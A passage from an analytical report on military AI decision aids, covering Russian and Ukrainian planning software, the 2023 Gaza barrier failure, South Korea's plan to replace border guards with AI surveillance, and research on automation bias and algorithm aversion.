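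Russia reportedly finished operational testing of Svod in December 2025 and expected to deploy it first to units in the Pokrovsk direction in April 2026. The account predates April, and there seems to be no reliable public evidence on whether those units received Svod or followed its suggestions. Russia's offensive in Donetsk stalled during 2026, but analysts attribute this mainly to Ukrainian strikes on supply routes, so the stall doesn't show how well Svod worked.

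Forbes suggests Svod is meant to make up for rigid command, slow decisions and a shortage of experienced junior officers. It could help an officer who has never had to combine a satellite image with a drone report. But such an officer is also the least likely to notice a bad suggestion, and in a rigid hierarchy may not dare to depart from one.

False reporting could do more damage than any weakness in the AI. On 16 October 2026, Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told President Putin that Russian forces had taken more than 1,800 square kilometres since 1 September. Boserup compares this with the Institute for the Study of War's count, based on geolocated footage, which showed a net loss of 122 square kilometres. That month, Russia's defence ministry also said its forces had captured Dobropillia, which Kyiv denied. A planning program that accepted the ministry's claim would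 treat the city as a safe starting point for the next attack.

The satellite images and drone video that Svod takes in could contradict a commander who reports capturing a village. A program that flagged the contradiction would be valuable, but it is unclear whether the army would keep using it after it embarrassed a general. Ukraine has also had bad data, as Delta's early map showed, but the cause there was a lack of checking.

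### Can software model an enemy who keeps changing?

Forbes also warns that Ukraine's adaptive tactics could limit Svod's usefulness. The same argument applies to Marichka. Planning software relies on lessons from past fighting, whether the program or its programmers learned them, and those lessons are a poor guide when an enemy changes methods.

The record of the past two years supports much of this. By the middle of 2025, Rubikon and the Russian command had a partly effective method of cutting off Ukrainian positions by striking the roads behind them, but it was losing its effect by the end of the year. In March 2026 Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions in the south. The Institute for the Study of War considers that armour could not even have come near the Russian drone zone in 2025. Russia gained about 4,850 square kilometres in 2025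 and about 120 in the first ten months of 2026. A program that projected the 2025 rate forward would have overestimated Russia's gains by a factor of more than 30.

However, human planners had the same past to learn from, and there is no record of how well they predicted 2026. A fair comparison would be between staffs with and without the software.

Much also stays the same. At Dobropillia in the autumn of 2026, Russia was still sending tiny groups of infantry past Ukrainian positions on foot, as it had since 2025. Roads, rivers and the weight limits of bridges change slowly, and people usually notice when they do. Enemy tactics matter very little when software calculates how long a battalion needs to reach Kupiansk, but they matter a great deal when it gives the battalion a 70% chance of holding the town.

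The period a program covers also matters. Model 13 divides the area from 5 to 50 kilometres beyond the line of contact into cells and forecasts the intensity of Russian drone attacks and reconnaissance in each cell for the next day, giving a range of possible values. It uses past drone activity, weather, terrain and the distance to the front. Antena 3's *Ce este „Modelul 13”, sistemul AI dezvoltat de NATO* reports that Ukrainian troops have started using it to decide where to place soldiers and equipment. A next-day forecast can account for an unexpected event by the day after it happens, while a three-month plan cannot adjust that quickly.

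Ukraine's defence ministry describes the forecasts as highly probable but has published no accuracy figures. They could be checked against the simple assumption that tomorrow's attacks will happen in the same places as today's. Drone attacks cluster around the same roads for weeks, so that assumption may already be right most of the time. Acting on a prediction can also change the result, as with the Pentagon's readiness forecasts. If Ukrainian units avoid the riskiest cells, Russian pilots will look for targets elsewhere.

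An enemy who understands the software can manipulate its recommendations. Suppose Marichka always recommended sending the reserve to the sector with the worst force ratio. Russian commanders who noticed the pattern could mass decoy vehicles opposite sector A, wait for the reserve to move there, and then attack sector C. Human commanders also fall for feints, but they don't all fall for the same one, as every headquarters using the same program might.

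Ukraine could measure how quickly its models go out of date, because Delta now holds long records of the fighting. Developers would test a model on records from after its training data ended and measure how fast its errors grew. If errors doubled within six weeks, staffs would know that a three-month-old model was dangerous to use. They could also see which predictions became unreliable fastest and leave those to officers.

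## The Gaza border in 2023: few troops behind an automated barrier

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed Palestinian group that governed Gaza, and its allies broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The case shows what can happen when commanders reduce troops because they trust sensors and remote-controlled weapons, which is why it comes up in South Korea's debate about replacing border guards with AI surveillance. No one has published a finding that an algorithm recommended how Israel deployed its troops around Gaza that month.

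### The barrier and the troops behind it

Israel finished the barrier in 2021. It is about 40 miles (65 kilometres) long and cost $1.1 billion. An underground concrete wall with sensors blocks tunnels, and the steel fence above it has radar, cameras and remote-controlled weapons. The system was only partly automatic, since soldiers called field observers watched the screens in control rooms and reported what they saw.

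The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) released the main findings of their inquiries in February 2025. The inquiries found that confidence in the barrier had led to fewer troops along the border, according to Zitun in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. DW reports that after a round of fighting in 2021, the military believed the underground wall had cut infiltration to a minimum. That may have been correct for tunnels, but Hamas responded by preparing to attack above ground, so even success against tunnels did not mean the border was safe.

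The military has not published how many soldiers it withdrew, so outsiders cannot calculate how many troops the barrier replaced. Some of the soldiers might have left even without the barrier, because the military had other reasons to keep troop numbers low. Commanders regarded Gaza as a secondary front, and three months before the attack Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the military to concentrate on Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and the West Bank.

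### Twelve soldiers per kilometre

JTA's *The IDF just released its report on Oct. 7* gives the military's figures of 767 soldiers on the border and more than 5,000 attackers. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* reports about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the fence, an average of one every 570 metres.

The 767 soldiers around Gaza covered 65 kilometres, or about 12 per kilometre, which is twice the infantry density of Ukraine's thinnest sectors. But they relied on a fence rather than the drones that Ukraine's infantry have to wear down attackers.

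The troops were also less evenly spread than the average suggests. Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave* reports a lower count of 671 soldiers, from the inquiry into the Operations Directorate, which allocates forces from the headquarters in Tel Aviv. They belonged to 14 companies, so an average company had 48 soldiers for 4.6 kilometres of border. Most of the soldiers were in outposts separated by long stretches of fence. Not everyone could fight, since only 90 of the 162 soldiers at the Nahal Oz outpost were armed.

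Planners had expected a far smaller attack. The worst case assessed by Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the Gaza border, was about 70 attackers at two places. The alert that morning was based on about 70 attackers at four to eight places. Sasipornkarn (2025), in *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*, compares the planners' maximum of eight entry points with the more than 60 routes available to Hamas. This is fairer than comparing eight with the 114 holes, because attackers on one route could cut several. Planners underestimated the number of attackers by a factor of more than 70, much more than they underestimated the number of places by either measure.

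The defenders had enough troops for the attack they expected, since their 671 soldiers would have outnumbered the 70 attackers by nearly ten to one. Given the same forecast, an integer programme like the one in the three-sector example would have found the deployment sufficient and might have released a few companies for the West Bank. Software could have helped only if someone had used it to test what would happen if the forecast were wrong.

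### From a wrong assumption to an empty fence

The forecast came from a belief about what Hamas wanted. According to the military's summary, reported in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), Israeli intelligence thought Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting, and Hamas used deception to encourage this view.

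Intelligence officers obtained Hamas's plan for a large invasion, which they called "Jericho Wall", and dismissed it as unrealistic. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* traces the warnings from 2018 to 2022, when Hamas was building up equipment to break through the barrier and drones to attack observation systems. Zitun reports that in July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then at the Operations Directorate, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but none were made. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff on 7 October, first heard of the plan two weeks after the attack.

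Software may have contributed to the misjudgement. According to Israel National News, Roni Numa, a retired general who heads a later inquiry into the handling of the plan, criticised the reliance on speech-to-text programs in place of listeners who knew Arabic. His criticism concerns intelligence collection rather than troop placement.

From about 9 p.m. the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence also noticed preparations for rocket fire, Hamas members entering tunnels and dozens of Israeli SIM cards becoming active inside Gaza. Shlomi Binder, who ran the Operations Directorate, told investigators that he learned of events in Gaza at around 2:30 a.m., according to Ynet's *Binder claimed he was updated on Oct. 7 early morning*. He said he ordered another sensor activated over the territory and scheduled a meeting of senior officers for 8:30. Nobody had reinforced the border when the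 attack began at 6:29.

Hamas then attacked the sensors and the soldiers at the same time. Drones dropped explosives on observation posts, communications towers and remote-controlled guns, while rockets drove soldiers into shelters. Ynet's *IDF probe*, which covers a September 2026 inquiry into the fall of the Paga outpost, reports that attackers struck the surveillance equipment there and that the soldiers moved into a fortified dining hall as the rockets fell. Nine attackers entered through the vehicle gate 26 minutes after the barrage began.

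A company guarding 4.6 kilometres depends on cameras to know where to send its soldiers. If the cameras fail, the soldiers know only what they can see from their own positions, and the company can no longer cover the gaps between outposts, even before anyone attacks it. The observers were inside bases that Hamas was attacking, so a surviving camera was of little use if nobody could watch its screen. Backup cameras of the same type, reporting to the same control room, would not have solved this problem.

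The command structure failed in a similar way. Middle East Eye reports that by 7 a.m. the attackers had killed the commander of the division's southern brigade and many company and platoon commanders. Headquarters could not replace the missing reports because the people who should have sent them were dead, besieged or fighting.

### The reserve came too late

A reserve can make up for a wrong forecast only if it arrives in time, as the three-sector example showed. One of the Gaza Division's emergency reserve battalions was on an exercise in the Golan Heights, at the other end of the country. Ynet's timeline shows that headquarters was far behind events.

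| Time | Attackers | Israeli headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| 6:29 to 7:00 | 1,175 cross under rocket and mortar fire | Issues an alert for about 70 attackers and starts sending available reserves south |
| 7:00 to 9:00 | About 600 more elite fighters join them | Orders full mobilisation at 7:28; at 8:00, decides to send two thirds of the West Bank Division's security forces |
| 9:23 | Besiege the Gaza Division's main command centre | Is receiving reports on little more than half of the incidents |
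| 9:40 | Continue to cross through open breaches | Authorises aircraft to attack anyone moving within a kilometre of the fence |
| 12:00 | About 5,500 have entered | Is still moving forces into the area |
| 13:00 | The assault has largely stopped | Begins to set up a new defensive line |

The first two waves account for about 1,775 people, so roughly two thirds of the attackers seem to have entered later, through breaches that nobody had closed. An internal report quoted in Ynet's *‘Can you guarantee it won't happen again?’* estimated that hundreds of armed and ready troops could have reached the border by 9:00 instead of 11:00. They could not have prevented the first attacks, but they might have kept out many of those who came later.

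A small success in the south makes this more plausible. Soldiers from the neighbouring division on the Egyptian border arrived at about 7:30, and tank crews kept two Hamas battalions from seizing communities around Kerem Shalom. At the northern end, a rescue force did not reach the Erez crossing until around 3 p.m., according to Ynet's *No defense plan, and 120 terrorists took over the base*.

Reserves also went to the wrong places. With the barrier's cameras out of action, some units chose where to go based on social media. At 10:40 headquarters noticed that troops had bunched up in the town of Sderot because they had seen viral videos of attackers there in pickup trucks.

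Aircraft were a poor substitute for ground troops. One officer told investigators that 100 fighter jets would not have helped that morning, because nobody had a plan for using them against an invasion. The order to attack anyone near the fence shows the danger of firing without good information, since JTA reports that it endangered hostages and civilians as well as attackers.

### Would more soldiers have been enough?

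The shortage of troops may not have been decisive. Across the whole day, the attackers outnumbered the soldiers on the border by seven or eight to one, but the 1,175 people in the first wave outnumbered the 671 soldiers by only 1.75 to 1. Under the three-to-one rule, a prepared defence should have held against that first wave. At Nahal Oz, the first 65 attackers faced 90 armed soldiers, and the outpost still fell after two more groups arrived.

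These defenders were not prepared. The company at Paga had trained mainly for disturbances along the fence, and the Paga inquiry found faults in its equipment and fighting positions. The base at Erez had no defence plan. Twice as many soldiers with the same training and shelters would probably have saved some places but increased the casualties in others. A few companies held 10 or 20 kilometres back, out of reach of the first strike and with orders to move as soon as the cameras stopped working, might well have achieved more.

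The mistaken view of Hamas explains more of the failure than the barrier does. It accounts for the small garrison, the poor training, the air force's lack of a plan and the muted response to the warnings. With the same view and no barrier, Israel would still have been unready. Working sensors would not have corrected that view. The field observers and their equipment had detected signs of Hamas activity well before the war, but officers higher up discounted them.

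The barrier still made the mistake more dangerous, because an army that doubts its fence has a reason to keep troops nearby even when it thinks the enemy wants peace. According to JTA, citing the newspaper Israel Hayom, the military's mistaken assumptions included that Hamas's plan was unrealistic and that the border defences would protect the nearby communities. These two assumptions supported each other, since commanders who thought the defences would hold would naturally have seen a plan to break through them as unrealistic.

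### How reliable the inquiries are

The military investigated itself, and the investigating officers had orders not to recommend action against individuals. Ynet's *Inside IDF’s secret probes of the Oct. 7 massacre and its failures* reports that about 400 officers drew on some 1,200 sources, and that some of them investigated battles in which they had fought. The officers compared surveillance footage, radio traffic, Hamas's own videos and testimony from both sides. The military has not released the full written inquiries.

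In 2025 the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, asked a panel of retired officers under Major General Sami Turgeman to grade 25 of these inquiries. The Jewish Chronicle reports that the panel graded ten green, ten orange and five red. Green inquiries were thorough enough to learn from. Orange ones established the facts but not the points of failure or the changes needed. According to All Israel News' *IDF's internal investigation finds major failures in military's preparedness*, red meant that the investigators had worked inadequately or unprofessionally, or had produced no usable recommendations. A red inquiry may therefore still contain accurate facts.

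The panel's own conclusions, as Israel National News summarises them, name six causes:

- a wrong conception of the threat from Hamas
- the intelligence failure
- the neglect of "Jericho Wall"
- a flawed organisational culture
- a lasting gap between the threats the military had defined and its preparations for them
- poor decisions about forces on the night before the attack

Neither an algorithm nor the barrier is on the list, although trust in the barrier could belong under the first or the fifth cause.

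The best-supported finding is that the military had useful warnings and did not act on them. The first inquiries had concluded that nobody, even at the lowest level, saw any sign of the attack coming. Turgeman's panel rejected this, saying that good intelligence existed and could have prompted an alert if analysts had handled it professionally. It also faulted the Gaza Division for leaving its deployment unchanged despite having critical information. Particle News' digest of other outlets' reporting, *IDF Expert Panel Faults Oct. 7 Probes, Triggers Rewrites and Reform Push*, lists the inquiry into intelligence on the eve of the attack among those rated green.

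The least reliable finding is the Operations Directorate inquiry's judgement that forces were deployed reasonably, given the chaos and that nobody had considered a large invasion realistic. The panel graded that inquiry red. The figure of 671 soldiers comes from the same inquiry, but a headcount is easier to get right than a judgement, and using 767 instead leads to much the same conclusions.

The finding about the barrier falls between these two. It is plausible, and the military had little to gain from inventing it. However, Particle News also lists the inquiry into Gaza strategy as red, and without a figure for the troops withdrawn, nobody can separate the barrier's effect from the effect of moving troops to other fronts.

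Better evidence may take years to emerge. Turgeman's panel could not examine political decisions. According to the Israeli news site Walla, Israel's High Court ordered the state comptroller in June 2026 to stop the audit of Gaza border defence. On 25 November the Knesset, Israel's parliament, voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill for a state commission of inquiry. Karmel reports in *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* that the commission would cover events since the 2014 Gaza war, a period that includes the years in which Israel built the barrier and reduced the number of troops behind it.

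## South Korea's plan to replace border guards with AI surveillance

South Korea plans to keep far fewer guards on its border with North Korea and use AI surveillance to direct them. The border is nearly four times as long as Gaza's, and the army on the other side is much stronger than Hamas. On 7 April 2026 Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back announced that front-line guards would fall from about 22,000 to about 6,000. Critics warned of a gap in the border's defences. Two days later Ahn replied on Facebook that 6,000 was a target for around 2040 and that the military would first review in stages whether the system worked, according to ABC Color's *Seúl aclara que la reducción de tropas en frontera intercoreana será "gradual"* (2026).

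### A shrinking army

South Korea's active forces shrank from 563,000 troops in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Militarnyi's *South Korea’s Army Shrunk by More Than 100,000 Troops in Six Years*. In those years it disbanded or merged 17 divisions and other large units, with the biggest cuts in the two provinces along the border. Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea looks to outsource military base security to private firms* says wartime mobilisation requires 500,000 troops.

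The main cause is the low birth rate. *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장* (송, 2026) gives the defence ministry's counts and projections of the men who reach conscription age each year.

| Year | Available men aged 20 |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 332,000 |
| 2022 | 257,000 |
| 2035 | 228,000 (projected) |
| 2043 | 120,000 (projected) |

The last figure is fairly reliable because the men who will be 20 in 2043 were born in 2023, a year with about 118,000 male births. Ahn expects the number of conscripts to fall from 220,000 in 2025 to about 160,000, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage*. The total is more than 118,000 because army conscripts serve for 18 months, so one and a half age groups are in uniform at once, which would be about 177,000 men before exemptions.

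The border guards number 22,000, about 5% of the active force, not the hundreds of thousands of troops that Ahn says it is "physically impossible" to keep lined up along the fence (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The ministry could keep the guards there for many years if it cut other units instead, so the plan reflects a choice about where soldiers are most useful. Most of the remaining fall in the number of young men comes after 2035, which leaves time to find out whether the sensors work.

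### From a line to a belt

These guards serve at general outposts (GOPs), positions along the fence south of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas. South Korea also has guard posts inside the zone and forward combat units behind the GOPs.

For about 70 years the army has guarded the fence as a continuous line. In October 2025 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told parliament that they would switch to defending a belt of ground, in three phases ending in 2040 (동아일보, *병력 6000명-AI로 지킨다는 휴전선… “北 기습 막기엔 역부족*, 2026). Under the plan Ahn described in April, 6,000 soldiers would stay at the GOPs and the other 16,000 would move to the rear. Those in the rear would go straight to the line if something happened (백, *GOP 병력 4분의1로 줄일 것… 3군 통합 사관학교, 지방으로*, 2026).

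On 19 October 2026, the army explained how it would reorganise its units. The brigades of each front-line division currently take turns on guard duty. Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*, reports that dedicated guard units would take over, leaving the combat brigades free to train. The army would first form a guard group in each of two divisions and, if the trial went well, a guard brigade in each corps. 오 (2026), in *육군, 군단별 'GOP 경비여단' 만든다… 경계병력 2만2000명→6000명*, reports that it would also raise a new infantry battalion for every forward brigade behind the line, to replace the strength lost to guard duty.

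| Target date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2027 | First guard groups, in the 5th and 22nd Infantry Divisions |
| 2028 | Upgrade of the GOP sensors and cameras |
| 2029 | First rebuilt guard post without a permanent garrison |
| 2031 | AI surveillance of the coast |
| 2033 | AI control system for guard operations |
| About 2040 | 6,000 guards, with robots, drones and remote-controlled weapons |

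Asia Economy's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* describes the guard post due in 2029. Soldiers would go there only for operations. The rest of the time, a tower would monitor the area with cameras, laser scanners and radar that penetrates foliage, and soldiers could fire its machine guns and grenade launchers remotely.

The plan depends on the 16,000 soldiers in the rear, but it is unclear whether the army will still have them in 2040. In October 2025 Ahn proposed an active force of 350,000, 100,000 fewer than now, with 150,000 civilians doing noncombat work. If the ministry makes part of that cut by not replacing the 16,000, the border will lose both most of its guards and the reserve meant to make up for them.

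### From alarm to patrol

The existing equipment and the published plans imply roughly this sequence:

1. A fence sensor, camera or radar registers movement. On the existing fence, an alarm narrows the location to a stretch of about 50 metres in the west and centre, or 30 metres in the east, according to Yang, in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*.
2. Software classifies whatever moved as a person, an animal or something else, and filters out what looks harmless.
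3. A soldier in a control room checks the remaining images.
4. The control room sends a response team and, if the intrusion looks like an attack, calls for troops from the rear.

The third step would be necessary even if the software recognised people perfectly. A person at the fence could be a defector, a raider or a North Korean soldier who has strayed over the line while building fortifications. *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops* (Yun, 2026) reports that incursions by North Korean troops have increased. South Korean soldiers respond to them with warning broadcasts and warning shots. Someone controlling a machine gun from a screen has to make the same judgement with less information.

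The fourth step involves a small allocation decision, since a team sent to one alarm is unavailable for the next. This decision is far simpler than the staff work that Park, Shim and Kim want to automate with their planning system.

### Why minutes matter more with fewer guards

The border is 248 kilometres long, so the density would fall from 89 guards per kilometre to 24. If a third of them are on duty at any time, the average gap between soldiers would grow from 34 metres to 124. The real gaps would be wider, because some of those on duty are cooking, driving or watching screens. Twenty-four guards per kilometre would still be twice the density around Gaza on the morning of the 2023 attack.

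When soldiers stand close together, the one who notices an intruder may also be able to stop them. When soldiers are farther apart, it is more likely that a camera detects the intruder and a team then has to travel to the site. If someone crosses the fence and walks at 4 kilometres an hour in an unknown southward direction, after an hour they could be anywhere in a half-circle with a radius of 4 kilometres.

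| Time until the team arrives | Distance walked | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7 km | 0.7 km² |
| 30 minutes | 2 km | 6 km² |
| 60 minutes | 4 km | 25 km² |

The search area grows with the square of the time, so a team that takes three times as long has nine times as much ground to cover. A drone that kept the intruder in view would avoid most of this searching, if it could fly in that night's weather and see through the trees.

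The army would also need time to bring in reinforcements during an attack. A 10-kilometre stretch would have about 240 guards instead of 890. By the three-to-one rule, which is only a rough guide, 890 guards could hold off about 2,700 attackers and 240 could hold off about 730. To restore the old strength, 650 soldiers would have to come from the rear. If they started 20 kilometres away and drove at 30 kilometres an hour, they would need 40 minutes on an open road, plus time to wake up, collect weapons and load the trucks.

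The new arrangement could be stronger than the old one if the roads stay open. Under the old one, most of the 22,000 guards would be stationed away from any attack, whereas a reserve of 16,000 could send several thousand soldiers to the 10 kilometres under attack. *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential* (Koo, 2026), a newspaper column critical of the plan, sensibly demands that the government secure the reserve's routes before it thins out the line.

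### How a small error rate uses up a guard force

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the length of the border. Placing a camera every 100 metres along the 248 km border would take 2,480 cameras. Each records 300 harmless movements a day, such as deer, birds and branches, and the software classifies 99% of them correctly. The other 1% produces three false alarms per camera, or 7,440 a day in total, which is about one every 12 seconds.

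At a minute per alarm, 16 operators working eight-hour shifts could check the images. The main demand on manpower comes from the alarms that an operator can't dismiss from the image alone. If each of these requires four soldiers for two hours, it takes the equivalent of one soldier's eight-hour shift.

| Software's error rate | Guards needed per day if operators dismiss 90% of false alarms | If fog means they can dismiss only half |
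|---|---|---|
| 1% | 744, or 12% of 6,000 | 3,720, or 62% |
| 0.1% | 74, or 1% | 372, or 6% |

In fog, false alarms from software that is right 99% of the time would occupy more than half of the smaller guard force South Korea plans. Sending patrols to check the same alarms would occupy 17% of today's 22,000 guards, who could probably cope. Software that is right 99.9% of the time would make false alarms manageable for the smaller force too.

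The army could also reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but the software would then miss more people. If North Koreans crossed once a week in this example, operators would see about 52,000 false alarms for every real one, so the army would be strongly tempted to lower the sensitivity.

### What the border sensors have done so far

South Korea has already tried to use sensors to reduce the number of guards it needs. In 2012, the military required the current system's fence sensors to detect 99% of intrusions. They detected 90% in tests, and the military lowered the requirement to 90%, 신대원 reports in *대북경계 근본적 한계?…GOP 경계 4분30초마다 오작동 경보*, citing documents that a lawmaker obtained from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Joint Chiefs justified the change by saying that the national industrial standard allows anything from 90% to 99%. Yang says that commanders at the time wanted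 credit for installing the system.

An army analysis in 2020 found that an alarm went off at each control room every four and a half minutes on average, or 320 times a day. Birds and strong wind could set it off. A division had only 19 real call-outs a month, so even with just one control room, it would have had about 500 alarms for every call-out. The system also had 2,749 faults between September 2015 and August 2020, about one and a half a day.

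In November 2020 a man crossed the fence on the eastern front, and the sensors did not work (Yang, in *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate*). Three months later the equipment worked, but soldiers missed a North Korean man eight of the ten times he appeared on surveillance cameras, even after alarms rang. He had crawled through a drain under the coastal fence, and soldiers caught him only after a search lasting hours, according to DefenseMirror's *S Korea to Install AI Based Security Systems to Curb Border Defection*. A lawmaker said that soldiers had become used to treating alarms as malfunctions.

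The one success since then has been an upgrade for the 22nd Division, which guards that part of the coast and received new thermal cameras with AI image analysis. The cameras passed a purchase test in 2023, and the upgrade was complete in December 2024, according to DefenseMirror's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security*. The procurement agency says the cameras address the problem of false alarms, but passing a purchase test does not show how many alarms the division gets on a windy night.

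The upgrade for the rest of the border would replace nearly all the existing equipment at a cost of 465.1 billion won, or about $350 million. All three companies in the 2025 field tests, held in the 9th Division's area, failed. Both companies tested in 2026 also failed, because they exceeded the limit on false alarms (전, 2026, *GOP 과학화경계 내년 예산 90% 잘려…51억만 사실상 ‘올스톱’*).

The limit was five false alarms a month for every 500 metres of sensor. A system that just met it along the entire border would produce 2,480 a month, or about 83 a day. If 100 control rooms shared them, each would get less than one a day, compared with 320 a day in 2020. This apparent improvement leaves out alarms that animals, wind or rain had set off, which the test did not count. The procurement agency classifies those as "unnecessary" rather than false, because the sensor correctly detected movement.

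This distinction makes sense for deciding whether a sensor is defective, but much less for deciding how many guards the border needs, because a soldier has to check an alarm before knowing that a deer caused it. A company could therefore pass the test with a system that still overwhelmed its operators, though every bidder failed. The tests also ran only from June to November, so they did not show how the equipment performed in winter.

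In another South Korean project, an AI mine detector found 75% of non-metal mines on a standard test ground but only 41% in natural terrain, according to *65억 들인 AI 지뢰탐지기, 군 도입 '0건'…현장 성능도 한계* (김, 2026). Its results for metal mines barely changed, so designers can't predict a system's field performance by subtracting a fixed amount from its test score.

### The objections and the ministry's replies

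The test results support critics who say the sensors are unreliable. The military says AI will reduce false alarms by distinguishing people from animals, and Ahn adds that the staged reviews will come before the troop cuts. The reviews are a good safeguard if a bad result can stop the process. It would help to set in advance how many missed crossings or unnecessary alarms would stop it, because the military has previously lowered its requirements after a failed test.

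A retired general who once commanded a front-line division told 동아일보 that sensors could watch a wide area with few troops but could not stop a surprise mass attack by an army far stronger than Hamas. Neither could 22,000 guards spread over 248 kilometres. The guards' job in a war is to raise the alarm and delay the enemy until the units behind them are ready. Ahn is relying on the 16,000 soldiers in the rear to respond to such an attack, which depends on how fast they can move.

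Hamas blinded Israel's cameras with small drones, and North Korea could attack South Korea's sensors on a much larger scale with artillery and jamming. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, warns that the more an AI system depends on a network, the greater the risk that a strike on one hub paralyses it. The control system planned for 2033 could create such a hub. The army could reduce the danger by letting each control room work alone and by treating the sudden loss of many cameras as an attack, so that the reserve moves without waiting for someone to confirm the attack on a screen.

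Some warnings about overconfidence come from the military. Shortly after the 2023 attack on Israel, Kim Seung-kyum, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told parliament that Israel's failure had started with too much faith in its surveillance technology.

Another objection is that the military lacks computing power. In April 2026 it had around 500 of the 50,000 graphics processors (GPUs) it estimated it needed, according to Asia Economy's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*. These chips train and run most AI models. Most of the 500 were at the Agency for Defense Development, which does research. The data centres and computer rooms of the ministry and the armed services had 91 between them.

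More money alone would not fix this quickly. In 2025 the agency dropped a plan to obtain 320 more GPUs because it had no suitable space for them. Existing centres lack power and cooling, and security rules bar the military from using commercial cloud services. New underground centres protected against electromagnetic pulses would cost more than 2 trillion won. A military official replied that the military was pursuing additional centres and would do AI research at an institute within the agency.

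However, the 50,000 GPUs are for all of the military's AI, and border surveillance needs only a small fraction of them. If, for illustration, one GPU could analyse the video from 20 cameras, the 2,480 cameras in the earlier example would need 124 GPUs. The ministry could find that many, and the 22nd Division's cameras already analyse images despite the shortage. The shortage is more likely to slow the training of better models on Korean terrain and weather, and the companies may need that training to pass the test.

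### Where the plan stands

In October 2026 the border still had about 22,000 guards, and the army still gave 2028 as the date for the new sensors. That date now looks unrealistic. According to 오마이뉴스's *내년도 국방예산 73조 2777억 원... 사상 처음으로 70조 원 돌파* (2026), the government wanted to raise the project's budget from 5.1 billion won in 2026 to 50 billion in 2027. On 16 November, after the second failed test, parliament's defence committee cut the 2027 figure back to about 5.1 billion. 전 reports that the cut makes it hard to start the main work in 2027 and that the new equipment could arrive a year or more late.

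The committee also told the procurement agency to rewrite the requirements to match field conditions and then run a fair and transparent competition (박, in *KF-21·아파치 예산 늘었는데…GOP·자폭드론은 왜 깎였나*). The agency is reportedly considering whether the requirements or the test conditions were too strict. The limit of five equipment faults a month may be unreasonably low for 500 metres of fence in the mountains, but excluding every alarm caused by an animal is clearly too generous. A better requirement would limit the total number of alarms that reach a soldier and set a minimum share of test intruders that the system must catch, in winter as well as summer.

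The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Defense budget for 2027 at record 72.6 trillion won eye on Opcon* (2026) covers the main budget changes but gives no final figure for the border sensors. Unless the Assembly restored the money and a new test is completed quickly, the two guard groups will start work in October 2027 with the old equipment along most of their fence. In that case, the army will learn whether dedicated guards do the job better than rotating brigades, but not whether 6,000 of them would be enough.

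## What reliance on machine recommendations does to decisions

The Israeli commanders who trusted their barrier made an error that resembles automation bias. The South Korean soldiers who missed a man on their surveillance screens made the opposite mistake, rejecting useful machine advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The soldiers had some excuse, since most of their alarms were false.

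Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot air defence missiles. The automated tracking and identification systems failed, crews followed an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings, and three people died. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

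### Who changes an answer

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and South Korea. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then identified ten more aircraft. In most of these rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They also chose at random whether the advice was correct.

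Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to rely on it too much.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support, because changing an answer is sometimes right. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correct, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong also changed more of their answers after AI advice, over a quarter compared with 18% among those who got them all right.

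In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences. This is good evidence that the cadets relied less on bad advice, but weaker evidence that military training was the reason, because the cadets had volunteered and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

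Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is open to doubt because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier-round trials with AI advice in total. The analysis has 516, which is nearly all of them. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

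### Experiments closer to military work

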